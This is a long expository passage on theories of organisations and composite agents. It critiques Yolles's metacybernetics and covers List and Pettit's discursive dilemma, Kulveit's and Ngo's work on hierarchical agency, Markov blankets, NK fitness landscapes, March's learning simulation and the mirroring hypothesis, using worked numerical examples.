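Yolles and Chiolerio measured imbalance by taking the gap between supply and demand at each node, squaring the gaps, adding them and taking the square root. This measure is zero only when supply equals demand at every node. They mistakenly state that it falls to zero when total supply equals total demand, but gaps of 3 and −3 cancel in total and still give an imbalance of √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2.

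On this task, the layered controller Cogitor5 stabilised 30% faster at the start than a flat controller, kept imbalance 2–5% lower and was 2–5% more efficient. The theory may not be the reason, because Cogitor5 also had a memory, safety limits, spare roles and a global signal, all of which an engineer could add without using metacybernetics. Removing one layer at a time would show which layers helped, and comparing Cogitor5 with a standard layered controller would show whether the theory adds anything.

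The quantum part of the proposal is an analogy. The design imitates "entanglement", in which the states of separate particles are linked, by sending every node the same summary. Yolles and Chiolerio also suggest that such a system might have "cyber-consciousness", but this is speculation, and the simulation provides no evidence for or against it.

No published work appears to apply Yolles's theory to a deployed language model. The preprint mentions language models only when it discusses another team's study of how the models' internal concepts cluster at three scales. Yolles and Chiolerio call artificial intelligence in general a typical second-order system, able to regulate itself but only within set strategies. By that classification, the shop's language model would be a second-order system, and the team that rewrites its prompts would be part of a third-order system. Nobody has tested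 whether the classification helps predict what the model or the team will do.

### What "autopoiesis" has come to mean

Yolles took the term autopoiesis from Maturana and Varela, who used it for a cell's self-production, and redefined it as the network of processes that connects a metasystem to its system.

In *Autopoiesis and Its Efficacy*, Yolles and Frieden (2021) describe how observations pass from the operating system to the metasystem, where they shape the ideate, and how plans and rules pass back. They write that Maturana and Varela's limitation of autopoiesis to biological systems "has been overcome".

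The new meaning of autopoiesis is much easier to satisfy. A shop satisfies it when the manager reads the weekly figures and changes the refund limit, because information has travelled up and a rule has travelled down, even though the shop has not produced any of its own parts. In the grid simulation, autopoiesis is the label for the second layer, which adjusts the nodes through ordinary feedback control with a memory of recent states. The simulated system does not make its own boundary either, because a programmer decided which nodes belonged to the grid.

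Conclusions that depended on a word's old meaning do not automatically carry over when a theorist redefines it. The original idea gave a reason to think that a cell has a stake in what happens to it, since it stops existing if its self-production fails. Yolles calls agencies in his sense "generic living systems", which suggests a similar stake, but a grid controller does not have one merely because it passes information between layers. Yolles and Frieden themselves warn that metaphors in the study of living systems can suggest links that do not exist.

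### What would count against the theory

Each order in the theory depends on a process such as autopoiesis or autogenesis, and in 2021 Yolles wrote that the causal agents behind these processes "must be axiomatic". Because the theory assumes these causes, no study of an organisation could show that the processes were absent. Critics can only ask whether the theory is useful, or test more specific claims built on it.

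Yolles made such claims in *Metacybernetics* (2026), where he tried to derive the theory from mathematics. He argued that odd-numbered orders must have two traits and even-numbered orders three. Five orders therefore have 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 12 traits, and separate sets for thinking, feeling and motivation bring the total to 36. The basic version of the theory had five traits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number is mathematically necessary.

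The derivation depends on a "penalty" that a system is supposed to minimise:

Λ(I) = (κ/2) I²

Here κ is a positive constant and I is Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Because the curve's second derivative, κ, is positive, Yolles concludes that the system must settle into one of two stable branches, and hence that there are two traits. This is wrong, because a curve with a positive second derivative everywhere is shaped like a bowl and has at most one lowest point, so it allows at most one stable state. Two stable states require a hump between them, as in y = x⁴ − 2x², which has its lowest points at x = −1 and x = 1. The numbers of traits therefore do not follow from the penalty. Yolles had used a group of language models to help derive the proofs and check their coherence.

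*Metacybernetics* (2026) also contains a prediction that Yolles calls falsifiable. He predicts that a fractal boundary separates the conditions in which a system makes one decision from those in which it makes another. A fractal is a shape whose roughness looks similar at every magnification. The boundary's dimension should lie between 1, the dimension of a smooth line, and 2, the dimension of a curve so crinkled that it fills an area. It should also be the same for a single device as for a whole network.

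A dimension in this range would only weakly support the theory, because many rough curves, including coastlines, have one, as would the boundaries predicted by many other models of self-similar systems. A dimension clearly outside the range would count against the theory. The requirement that the dimension stay constant from device to network is more demanding, but Yolles reports no measurements of it.

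Yolles applies the theory to real events, though he describes the cases as "illustrative rather than validatory". One is an analysis of Iran after the killing of its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Yolles reports that Iran had by then crossed all three of his thresholds for collapse, including a score below 0.4 on an index of how well a system's parts work together. But he estimated that score at 0.38 to 0.46, and most of that range is above 0.4. A convincing test would require him to publish the thresholds and scores for several countries before anyone knew what would happen to them.

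### Reviewers and users

The journal *Systems* publishes reviewers' reports alongside some of its articles, including three by Yolles. These reports are unusually informative because few people outside his circle have written about the theory in detail. Some of the reviewers admired the papers.

*Diagnosing Complex Organisations with Diverse Cultures* (Yolles and Rautakivi, 2023) is the theory paper behind the study of ASEAN. One reviewer called it "just an extensive literature survey" and complained that one passage consisted only of vague statements with the word "may", and that the later pages cited hardly anyone except Yolles. Yolles and Rautakivi replied that the work is a new paradigm and that other authors were only beginning to develop the model, adding that "most are my old students". They rewrote the passage, but the reviewer thought the basic problems remained. In their second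 reply, they questioned the reviewer's competence.

A more serious criticism concerned Yolles (2024), *Diagnosing Market Capitalism*, which assigns mindsets to economic ideologies. A reviewer could not see how Yolles had arrived at the classifications and wrote that readers simply had to believe them. Yolles answered that the tables rested on at least two books and probably 30 papers. This shows where the categories came from, but not that another person using them would classify the same ideology the same way. Raters need to agree in this way before anyone can test the theory on organisations.

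The same paper used a language model to score how egoistic or altruistic each ideology was. The reviewer asked for the prompts, the data and the method of calculation, and pointed out that repeated runs gave different results. Yolles replied that the model's output did not include the method for calculating the percentages, and that the scores were "at best indicative". Another reviewer objected to the word "metacybernetic", arguing that combining ideas from several fields does not produce a higher-level theory.

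Independent uses of Yolles's theory are hard to find. He cites a study of pharmaceutical regulators, but he co-wrote it. Chiolerio is the best example of wider interest, because he comes from a different field and had proposed a fourth order of cybernetics for liquid systems in 2020, but he too became a co-author.

The third set of reports concerns Yolles (2022), *Consciousness, Sapience and Sentience*. One reviewer found undefined terms and a sentence that seemed to explain intrinsic information in terms of itself. The other highly praised the paper and recommended publication, but called it "preposterous" to suppose that intelligent artificial systems would have to follow Yolles's architecture. Yolles corrected a table and moderated some conclusions, but left several of the broader points unanswered for lack of space. Four years later he went further and described Cogitor5 as the only viable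 architecture with five orders. The grid simulation cannot support that claim, because it compared Cogitor5 with only one alternative, which had a single layer.

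## Agents composed of agents

In Yolles's theory, the agents in an agency may themselves be agencies, but he gives no test for when a collection of agents becomes an agency. A crowd in a shopping centre is probably just a collection. A court seems different, because lawyers try to predict what "the court" will decide and expect its judgments to be consistent with one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the conditions under which a group's judgments are consistent.

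### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
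|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's own judgments are consistent. A court that voted on every question would hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant was not liable. It could instead vote only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant is not liable, or only on the two premises, in which case the defendant is liable. List and Pettit called this the discursive dilemma.

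They proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No procedure can guarantee all this and also meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
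- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the procedure treats all propositions alike, and its verdict on each depends only on members' judgments about that proposition.

The three judges show why. "The contract was valid", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have the support of two judges. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the court to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "the defendant is liable". This implies that the contract was valid, which the court has rejected.

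A group can avoid contradictions by giving something up. Its members can talk until they can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority view is then the view of the member in the middle, so it is consistent. The group can also give up anonymity and let one person settle conflicts, as company directors often do. It can give up systematicity by voting on the premises and deducing the rest. Or it can give up completeness and require a special majority. With k propositions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions. The court, with three propositions and three judges, would need unanimity, and in this case it would decide nothing.

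### Judgments that no member holds

A group that votes on premises can adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third cannot bear the loss. All three therefore oppose buying the guard, but each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company buys it.

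In *Group agency and supervenience* (2005), List and Pettit concluded that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot in general be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition alone. It has to depend on their whole sets of judgments across many propositions. A company's decision therefore can't always be predicted from its members' opinions of that decision. List and Pettit saw nothing mysterious in this, because the members' judgments and the procedure for combining them still determine the group's judgment. This makes the group's judgment weakly emergent at most.

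The same difficulty arises over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. If the party wants a coherent programme, its earlier votes limit what it can decide in September, even if most members then prefer something else.

Philosophers who reject group agents object that this treats members as passive inputs, although members can vote strategically. If the court votes on premises, Judge 1, who thinks the defendant should not be held liable, can get that result by falsely voting that there was no valid contract. The court's "belief" that the contract was invalid would then reflect one judge's tactics, and anyone who relied on it to predict the next contract case would be badly wrong. This is a good objection to taking group judgments at face value, but not to the theorem, which also applies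 when members vote honestly. How much it matters in practice depends on how often members misreport their views, which researchers can study.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites List and Pettit's later work in suggesting that fully automated corporations could have beliefs and motives distinct from those of their AI agents. The theorem supports the claim about beliefs but does not directly apply to motives. It also has less force if the agents are copies of one model with the same information, because they would presumably vote alike and no dilemma would arise. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it is still an open question whether copies with different prompts can do better together than alone.

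### Relations between a whole and its parts

Jan Kulveit wants a general theory of systems in which a superagent is composed of subagents, which he discusses in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the language model Claude. He counts something as an agent if the intentional stance, which explains behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, describes it briefly and well. He is interested in systems where this holds for at least two levels at once, such as a company and its departments.

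When the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (2022) announced its plans, it distinguished "horizontal" relations from "vertical" ones. Horizontal relations hold between peers, such as two firms or two countries, and game theory describes them well. Vertical relations hold between a composite agent and its parts. For example, a team and the company it belongs to may compete for the loyalty of the same employee.

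In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit suggested that the trouble with a cult is that the group gains agency while its members lose it. A standard model has difficulty showing this because the members say they approve and their current preferences match what the cult wants, so no conflict appears in the model. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, both the family and its members can become more capable of getting what they want.

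He set three requirements for a mathematical theory of such systems:

1. The objects at every level are of the same type, so the theory is "scale-free".
2. The theory is expressive enough for real situations.
3. The objects are agents, meaning that they somehow represent intentionality (goals and beliefs).

As examples of the second requirement, he said the theory should allow for conflicts between levels and for cases where a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense. It should also allow different levels to hold different beliefs, and one level to have goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. His most ambitious hope was for a theory that could define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, or for its values to change in a way the subagents would consider fair.

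Existing theories each cover part of what is needed to describe agents composed of agents. Game theory has agents with goals, but it usually puts them all on one level. Voting theory adds a group level, but its output is a decision or a contract, which is a different type of object from a voter. It also has no good way to describe how the group changes its voters. List and Pettit's example of a court shows this gap, since their theorem addresses when the court's judgments are coherent but not what the court wants from its judges.

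Markets do better, because traders set prices and prices influence traders. But Kulveit thought buying and selling too narrow a form of interaction, since real members of a group also advise one another, make side deals and sabotage themselves. Another candidate, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), provides operations that combine several agents into one superagent, which can be held to the same standard of rationality as an individual. Kulveit objected that the framework's objects represent actions well but have no goals of their own, so it cannot express "the cult wants its members to be more devoted". Stafford Beer's recursion also repeats one pattern at every level, but the pattern consists of management functions.

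### Active inference and Markov blankets

Kulveit thought that the most promising mathematics was related to active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect, and when a prediction is wrong, it can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea can give up the expectation or pick up the cup. Predictions that the brain hardly ever gives up, such as a normal body temperature, act as goals. Kulveit liked the theory because it makes beliefs and goals the same type of object. But he told Filan that it was unfinished, comparing it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and he did not claim to have derived a theory of hierarchical agency from it.

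To apply active inference to nested systems, a theorist has to say where each agent ends. Friston and his colleagues use a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside statistically. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside, or the reverse:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Here μ is the internal state, η the external state and b the state of the blanket. For a cell, b is roughly the state of its membrane. The blanket has a sensory part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. Blankets can be nested. A cell has one, its organ has a larger one, and the whole body has one that is larger still.

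The online shop's complaints form can serve as a simple blanket. Suppose half the customers who write in are angry. The form marks 80% of angry messages as urgent but only 20% of calm ones. The complaints team sees only that mark, and takes 90% of urgent messages and 10% of the others seriously. Overall, the team takes 74% of angry customers and 26% of calm ones seriously, so its judgments are related to customers' moods. Among urgent messages, however, it takes 90% seriously whether the customer is angry or calm. Angry customers send 80% of these messages, so 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% are both angry and taken seriously, which matches the formula.

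The main criticism is that one can draw such blankets almost anywhere, so having one cannot be what distinguishes agents from other things. In a row of unevenly spaced dominoes, for example, each may or may not knock over the next. Once we know whether the second and fourth fell, we learn nothing more about the third by looking at the rest of the row. The third domino therefore has a blanket, as does any run of dominoes in the middle of the row, and these blankets are nested. More generally, every variable in a network of causes has a blanket consisting of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

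Defenders can add conditions, for example that the system must maintain its own blanket and act as if it predicted what lies outside. These conditions are sensible, but once they are added, they identify the agent and the blanket contributes little. The blanket also depends on which variables the theorist includes. If angry customers can also telephone the team, the form no longer separates the team from the customers' moods.

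Neural networks raise a similar problem. A commenter on the research group's announcement pointed out that we can describe a three-layer network in training as one agent or as three agents that pass messages, and that the training process is the same either way. The commenter thought the division became informative if the layers specialised, so that rewards for one task changed only one layer. Unlike the one-agent description, the three-agent description would then predict which layer will change.

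### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, also wants a scale-free theory, one that applies equally to a country, a company, a person and the parts of a person's mind. He objects that active inference favours one level, because it treats the parts of an agent as cooperating and separate agents as competing and bargaining. He argues that the parts compete too, since one of a person's goals is often the biggest obstacle to another.

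The standard alternative, expected utility theory, describes an agent as maximising the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, a group of such agents that is itself such an agent must, given some plausible assumptions, maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo thinks this is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes and each values every extra cake equally. If Alice gets a cakes and her weight is w, the group maximises

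w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a)

With w = 0.6 the group gives Alice every cake, and with w = 0.4 it gives them all to Bob. With w = 0.5 the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the group has no preference. No weight makes an even split the single best choice. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would have an incentive to break the agreement.

Ngo proposes coalitional agency, in which subagents agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. For example, two people sharing a cake can agree that one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. For a whole mind or organisation, he suggests an internal prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to select plans and votes to settle values. He hypothesises that idealised agents who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this.

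Readers objected that Alice and Bob would not choose an arrangement if another was better for both, and that the arrangements that remain are exactly those that maximise a weighted average. They also objected that the two could agree to give every cake to whichever of them was cheaper to bake for. If neither knew in advance who that would be, each could expect more than five cakes. Ngo accepted the second point for ideal bargainers, but replied that such a deal rewards Alice for lying about her costs and whoever gets no cakes for leaving once the costs are known.

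Much of this disagreement is about how ideal the bargainers are. If they can check each other's claims and bind themselves permanently, a weighted average probably works well. People in organisations usually can't do either, so Ngo's approach seems the better starting point for a firm. But Ngo himself called it a sketch, and nobody has shown that bargaining leads to the arrangement he describes.

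### The automated firm

*A Phylogeny of Agents* (2025) suggests that researchers stop looking for a single right description of a composite agent. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which scent works like a price, a biologist as one organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that stores and processes information. The paper proposes tracing how each field developed its way of describing agents, much as biologists trace the ancestry of species, and using this history to work out which descriptions can be combined.

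Its main example is a firm run entirely by AI systems. The firm can look aligned (acting as people want it to) or misaligned, depending on how it is described.

| Description of the firm | What the observer looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | It obeys market rules and earns money for shareholders | Aligned |
| Decision-theoretic | It carries out its stated objective | Aligned |
| Cooperative | It adds to a race that harms everyone | Misaligned |
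| Biological | It is efficient but could collapse after a shock | Misaligned |

The verdicts are compatible because they are about different things. A firm can obey the law and achieve its objective while being fragile and harming others. The example shows the risk of checking only one of these, but it gives no reason to think that the facts about the firm vary with the observer. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that agency itself depends on a frame of reference.

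The evolutionary comparison is still a research proposal, and *A Phylogeny of Agents* contains no worked-out family tree. Deriving a prediction from each of the four descriptions would be a more direct way to compare them. For instance, the biological description implies that a firm whose AI systems are all alike will recover more slowly from an unfamiliar problem than one with varied systems.

### Do subagents explain anything?

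A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether the key issue was simply whether the agent at the top was aligned. Kulveit replied that a superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a weak superagent composed of students. He also said he expected the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

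The commenter answered that a human mind is a poor example. They said that computer scientists like the idea of a mind made of agents much more than neuroscientists do, and that one can model a mind that way but "it's not doing much useful work". They thought advanced AI systems would have separate components with different abilities, but that these would not be much like agents either.

Saying that a person's "tea-drinking part" outvoted their "working part" explains little if the only evidence for either part is that the person stopped work to drink tea. Companies don't have this problem, because their staff are clearly agents, and an investigator can interview them and move them to other jobs. Claims about subagents in minds and neural networks need a stricter test of what counts as one. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's suggestion that a subagent must respond strategically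 to its own situation in the wider world. A department that hides money before a budget review would pass this test, but a brain area that detects edges presumably would not.

The commenter also doubted that a single formalism was the right goal, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining several partial tools. Kulveit replied that a mathematical definition would hold up better as AI systems became more capable. His example was training a model to make text "less surprising". A developer can define surprise with a formula or let the model apply its own understanding of the word. That understanding may drift if training relies on it heavily.

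Other readers questioned whether any theory could apply unchanged at every scale. One warned that in physics, the rules for large collections often differ from those for their parts. Another argued that a scale-free theory would miss the role of selection, because ants in a colony cooperate largely because they survive or die together. That fits Wilson's rule about selection at the level of the whole. *Notes on Compositional Agency* also conjectures that groups behave differently above a certain size, because more than about 1,000 people cannot communicate well enough to share complex values, so their main goal becomes survival. Its evidence is a handful of examples, such as a Japanese family firm that lasted for almost 1,500 years. A proper test would compare many organisations and check whether the larger ones drifted further from their founding purposes.

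### When two players count as one

A reviewer of Kulveit's post was not convinced that hierarchy mattered so much, but thought someone should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent. The reviewer offered a small model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A player or the pair has intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its choice the single best one.

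Suppose both players flip coins. Each can have intent individually, because flipping is the best choice for a player who wants to avoid being matched and believes the other will anticipate any fixed choice. The pair cannot have intent, because all four results are equally likely. Whatever the pair's goal, the value of flipping is the average value of the four results, so some fixed pair of choices is at least as good. If the players instead choose heads and tails, the pair does have intent, since it might want that result.

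The model shows that two agents can form a pair that is not itself an agent. But it also classifies too many pairs as collective agents. For example, two strangers in different cities who both always choose heads would count as one.

### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a theory that meets Kulveit's first requirement. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, as active inference does, and define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies them together for each outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This produces another probability distribution, so the combination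 is the same type of object as its parts.

They then asked when every member gains by joining. A member gains if its average utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Suppose a language model that answers complaints contains two tendencies with equal weight. Both strongly favour sending a replacement, but one prefers refunds to refusals and the other prefers the reverse.

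| | Replace | Refund | Refuse | Average utility for each tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tendency alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second tendency alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool, because it shifts probability towards the outcome they agree on, but both lose from the simple average. Lee and colleagues proved that simple averaging, with any weights, can never make some members better off without making another worse off. They proved the same for logarithmic pooling when there are only two possible outcomes. The pool then lies between the members' probabilities, so it always moves at least one of them away from its favourite outcome. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but for some groups no choice of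 weights does so.

An agent may also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, which is a simple version of the vertical conflict that Kulveit wanted to describe. However, the theory has no obvious way to represent a group wanting its members to change. It also treats predicting an outcome as favouring it. Lee and colleagues defend this by pointing out that developers train networks to assign high probability to real text. But a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance may be hoping for sun, and a network's predictions may be no closer to being its goals.

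*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts its observable behaviour. The method compares a detailed causal model, in which each member pursues its own goal, with a simpler model that has a single agent. The group qualifies if the simpler model reproduces the causal relationships in the detailed one, including the effects of interventions. The definition excludes trivial cases by requiring the agent to behave differently in at least two circumstances.

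Jørgensen and colleagues applied this to the learning program that Kenton and colleagues had described as either one agent or two. Its actor chooses the actions that its critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims at the reward, but together they seem to. Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 and action B gives a reward of 5. A critic with accurate predictions leads the actor to choose B, and if a programmer swaps the rewards, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to A. A model with one reward-seeking agent predicts the same choices without including the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues thus supplied an argument for the one-agent model, which Kenton and colleagues had not justified.

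The one-agent model can fail if the critic has not been trained on any results of B. The critic may then wrongly predict a reward of 2 for B, so the actor keeps choosing A. Because the critic's predictions for A are correct, the results of A never correct its error about B. We then need the two-part description to explain why the program keeps getting a reward of 3 when B would give more.

Jørgensen and colleagues also used their framework to measure how far different voting rules turn voters into a collective agent, which makes agency a matter of degree for groups as well. In the shop, their approach would treat the complaints team as the actor and the customer ratings as a stand-in for the critic. If ratings rose and fell with the shop's profits, a model of one profit-seeking agent might predict the team's decisions well. But customers give high ratings for refunds that lose the shop money,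 so that model would predict fewer refunds than the team pays.

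## Organisations as complex adaptive systems

A shop whose staff all wanted profit could still settle on a poor way of handling complaints. Suppose it has to choose who answers complaints and how they decide on refunds. The language model does better with a fixed refund limit, while experienced staff do better when they can use their judgement. Weekly profit, in thousands of pounds, might look like this:

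| | Fixed refund limit | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers | 6 | 3 |
| Staff answer | 5 | 9 |

If the shop starts with the language model and a fixed limit, changing either one alone lowers profit. A manager who tries one change at a time will therefore keep this arrangement and never find the one that earns 9. Biologists call such a set of arrangements and their payoffs a fitness landscape. The arrangement that earns 6 is a local peak because it earns more than every arrangement that differs by one choice.

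The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of an adaptive field in 1932. *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field* (Gerrits and Marks, 2014) traces how social scientists adopted it. Researchers who study organisations have mainly used it to predict when firms will get stuck and how much they will differ from one another.

### Kauffman's NK model

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, wanted a landscape whose ruggedness he could adjust. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used it to study adaptation as a series of "uphill walks". Applied to a firm, N is the number of yes-or-no choices the firm makes, and K is the number of other choices that affect how much each one contributes:

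fitness = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N

Each contribution φᵢ depends on choice i and on K others. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) analyses a version in which the choices form a ring and the K others are the next K along the ring. A program draws the contributions at random, usually between 0 and 1. With ten choices and K = 0, it draws two numbers per choice, or 20 in all. With K = 9, each contribution depends on all ten choices, so the program needs 1,024 numbers per choice, or 10,240 in all. The simulated firm then changes one choice at a time, keeps any change that raises the total, and stops when no single change helps.

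When K is 0, there is only one peak. Each choice has a better setting whatever the others are, so a firm that improves its choices one by one always reaches the best arrangement.

When K is N − 1, changing any one choice alters every contribution, so neighbouring arrangements have unrelated totals. An arrangement is a local peak if it beats its N neighbours. It is one of N + 1 arrangements that are equally likely to be the best of the group, so its chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N arrangements, so the expected number of peaks is

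2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93. Durrett and Limic report an early estimate that a firm that starts at random and moves to better neighbours takes about log₂ N steps on average to reach a local peak. With ten choices, that is three or four improvements before the firm gets stuck.

*An analysis of NK landscapes* (Buzas and Dinitz, 2021) derived an expression for the expected number of peaks. Even one link per choice (K = 1) is enough to produce many peaks. In 1,000 such simulations with 96 choices, Durrett and Limic found between 128 and more than 30 million. However, the best peaks were similar to one another. In a simulation with 256 choices, a typical peak differed from the highest one in 40 to 75 choices, whereas two random arrangements would differ in about 128. This suggests that when choices interact only a little, successful firms should look fairly alike, and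 a firm that is stuck may not be far from the best arrangement.

### Why firms stay different

Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, applied this idea to a population of firms that adapt by small changes while selection removes weak performers. When the landscape has several peaks, the one a firm finds depends on where it started, so its form at founding has a lasting effect. Two shops with the same goal and market and equally competent managers could therefore remain different for decades because one began with a call centre and the other with a website.

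Like many other theories, Levinthal's predicts that firms keep old habits. More distinctively, it predicts that this persistence depends on how strongly a firm's choices interact. In his model, firms whose choices interact strongly, called tightly coupled firms, often fail when the environment changes, and those that survive tend to be the ones that successfully "reorient". Levinthal found no such link between survival and reorientation for loosely coupled firms, which can adapt through small changes.

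To test this, researchers would have to measure the interactions separately from the persistence they are supposed to explain. Lindlbauer, Kor and Singh (2025) provide a partial test. They found that large, diversified American firms with greater information complexity made smaller changes in how they divided resources among their divisions. This fits the idea that complex firms get stuck, but information complexity is not K. Managers with too much information might also delay decisions that don't affect one another.

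The landscape can also change because of what others do. In Kauffman and Johnsen's example, once a frog develops a sticky tongue, a fly would benefit from slippery feet. Similarly, if a rival shop offers instant refunds, a strict refund policy may stop being a peak.

### March's model of learning

Organisations also have to decide how to divide their effort between exploration, which means trying new possibilities, and exploitation, which means refining what they already do. The organisation theorist James March thought learning tends to favour exploitation because its results come sooner and are more certain. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), he built a simulation in which this tendency can leave a whole organisation with false beliefs.

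Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Fifty people hold a belief about each fact, which is 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organisation also has a "code", meaning its official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In each period two things happen:

- **People learn from the code.** Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation.
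- **The code learns from people.** It looks only at those whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own, and tends to adopt their majority view. The chance that it keeps a belief they reject is (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the size of the majority against it.

For example, suppose p₂ is 0.5 and eight people know more than the code. If six of them disagree with it about some fact and two agree, k is 4, and the code keeps its belief with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

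March ran each set-up 80 times. The people and the code always ended up with identical beliefs. These were more accurate when people learned slowly from the code, and most accurate when the code also learned quickly. Someone who adopts the code's beliefs at once usually becomes better informed, but the code can no longer learn anything from them. Slow learners keep unusual beliefs long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones.

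This creates a conflict of interest. In organisations with both fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge but the fast ones gained more from it, so nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

New staff can have a similar effect. They know less on average than the people they replace, but what they know is less likely to be in the code already. When March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period, an organisation with no turnover first learned and then gradually lost its knowledge, until it did no better than guessing. Its members had come to agree, so nobody was left to correct the code. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced in each period prevented this. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which made the simulation more realistic, also found that a low rate of turnover helped and that it reduced the harm from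 rapid socialisation.

The result depends on how people learn. In March's model, people never observe reality or learn directly from colleagues, but real clerks do both. March also assumes that the organisation can identify its better-informed members. If the shop's manager identified them by customer ratings, the official rules would come to resemble the habits of the clerks who gave the most refunds, and slow socialisation would do little to correct that.

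The model also does not show that a balance is always best. When the facts are fixed and there is no turnover, slower socialisation gives better final beliefs, but the organisation takes longer to reach them, so the right speed depends on how long it can wait. A retail chain could test the prediction by randomly assigning branches a shorter or longer induction course and comparing how their procedures performed several years later.

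In a second model in the same paper, March compared a firm with competing firms whose results vary at random. With one rival, a higher average always improves the firm's chance of coming first, and greater variability makes no difference. With many rivals, variability matters more, because only an exceptional result beats them all. Training that makes a firm more reliable could therefore raise its average performance but lower its chance of leading the market.

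### Do products mirror the organisations that make them?

Researchers have collected much more field evidence on the mirroring hypothesis, the idea that a product's structure corresponds to the structure of the organisation that makes it. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". Two components rarely work together unless their designers have agreed on how to connect them, so teams that never talk are unlikely to produce components that depend on each other.

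The influence can also run the other way, when managers group people because their tasks are connected. Both cases are close to Simon's near-decomposability, in which links are dense within groups and sparse between them.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the hypothesis on software by comparing products built by large, scattered communities of volunteers with similar products built by small, dedicated teams, mostly in firms. They expected the volunteers' products to be more modular, meaning that a change in one part would affect fewer other parts.

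Their measure was propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain. In their six-file example, file A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could therefore affect E, C and A. Counting every such pair, including each file's effect on itself, gives 15 out of a possible 36, or 42%. Without the link between A and C, the figure would be 12 out of 36, or 33%.

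| Type of product | Volunteer community | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
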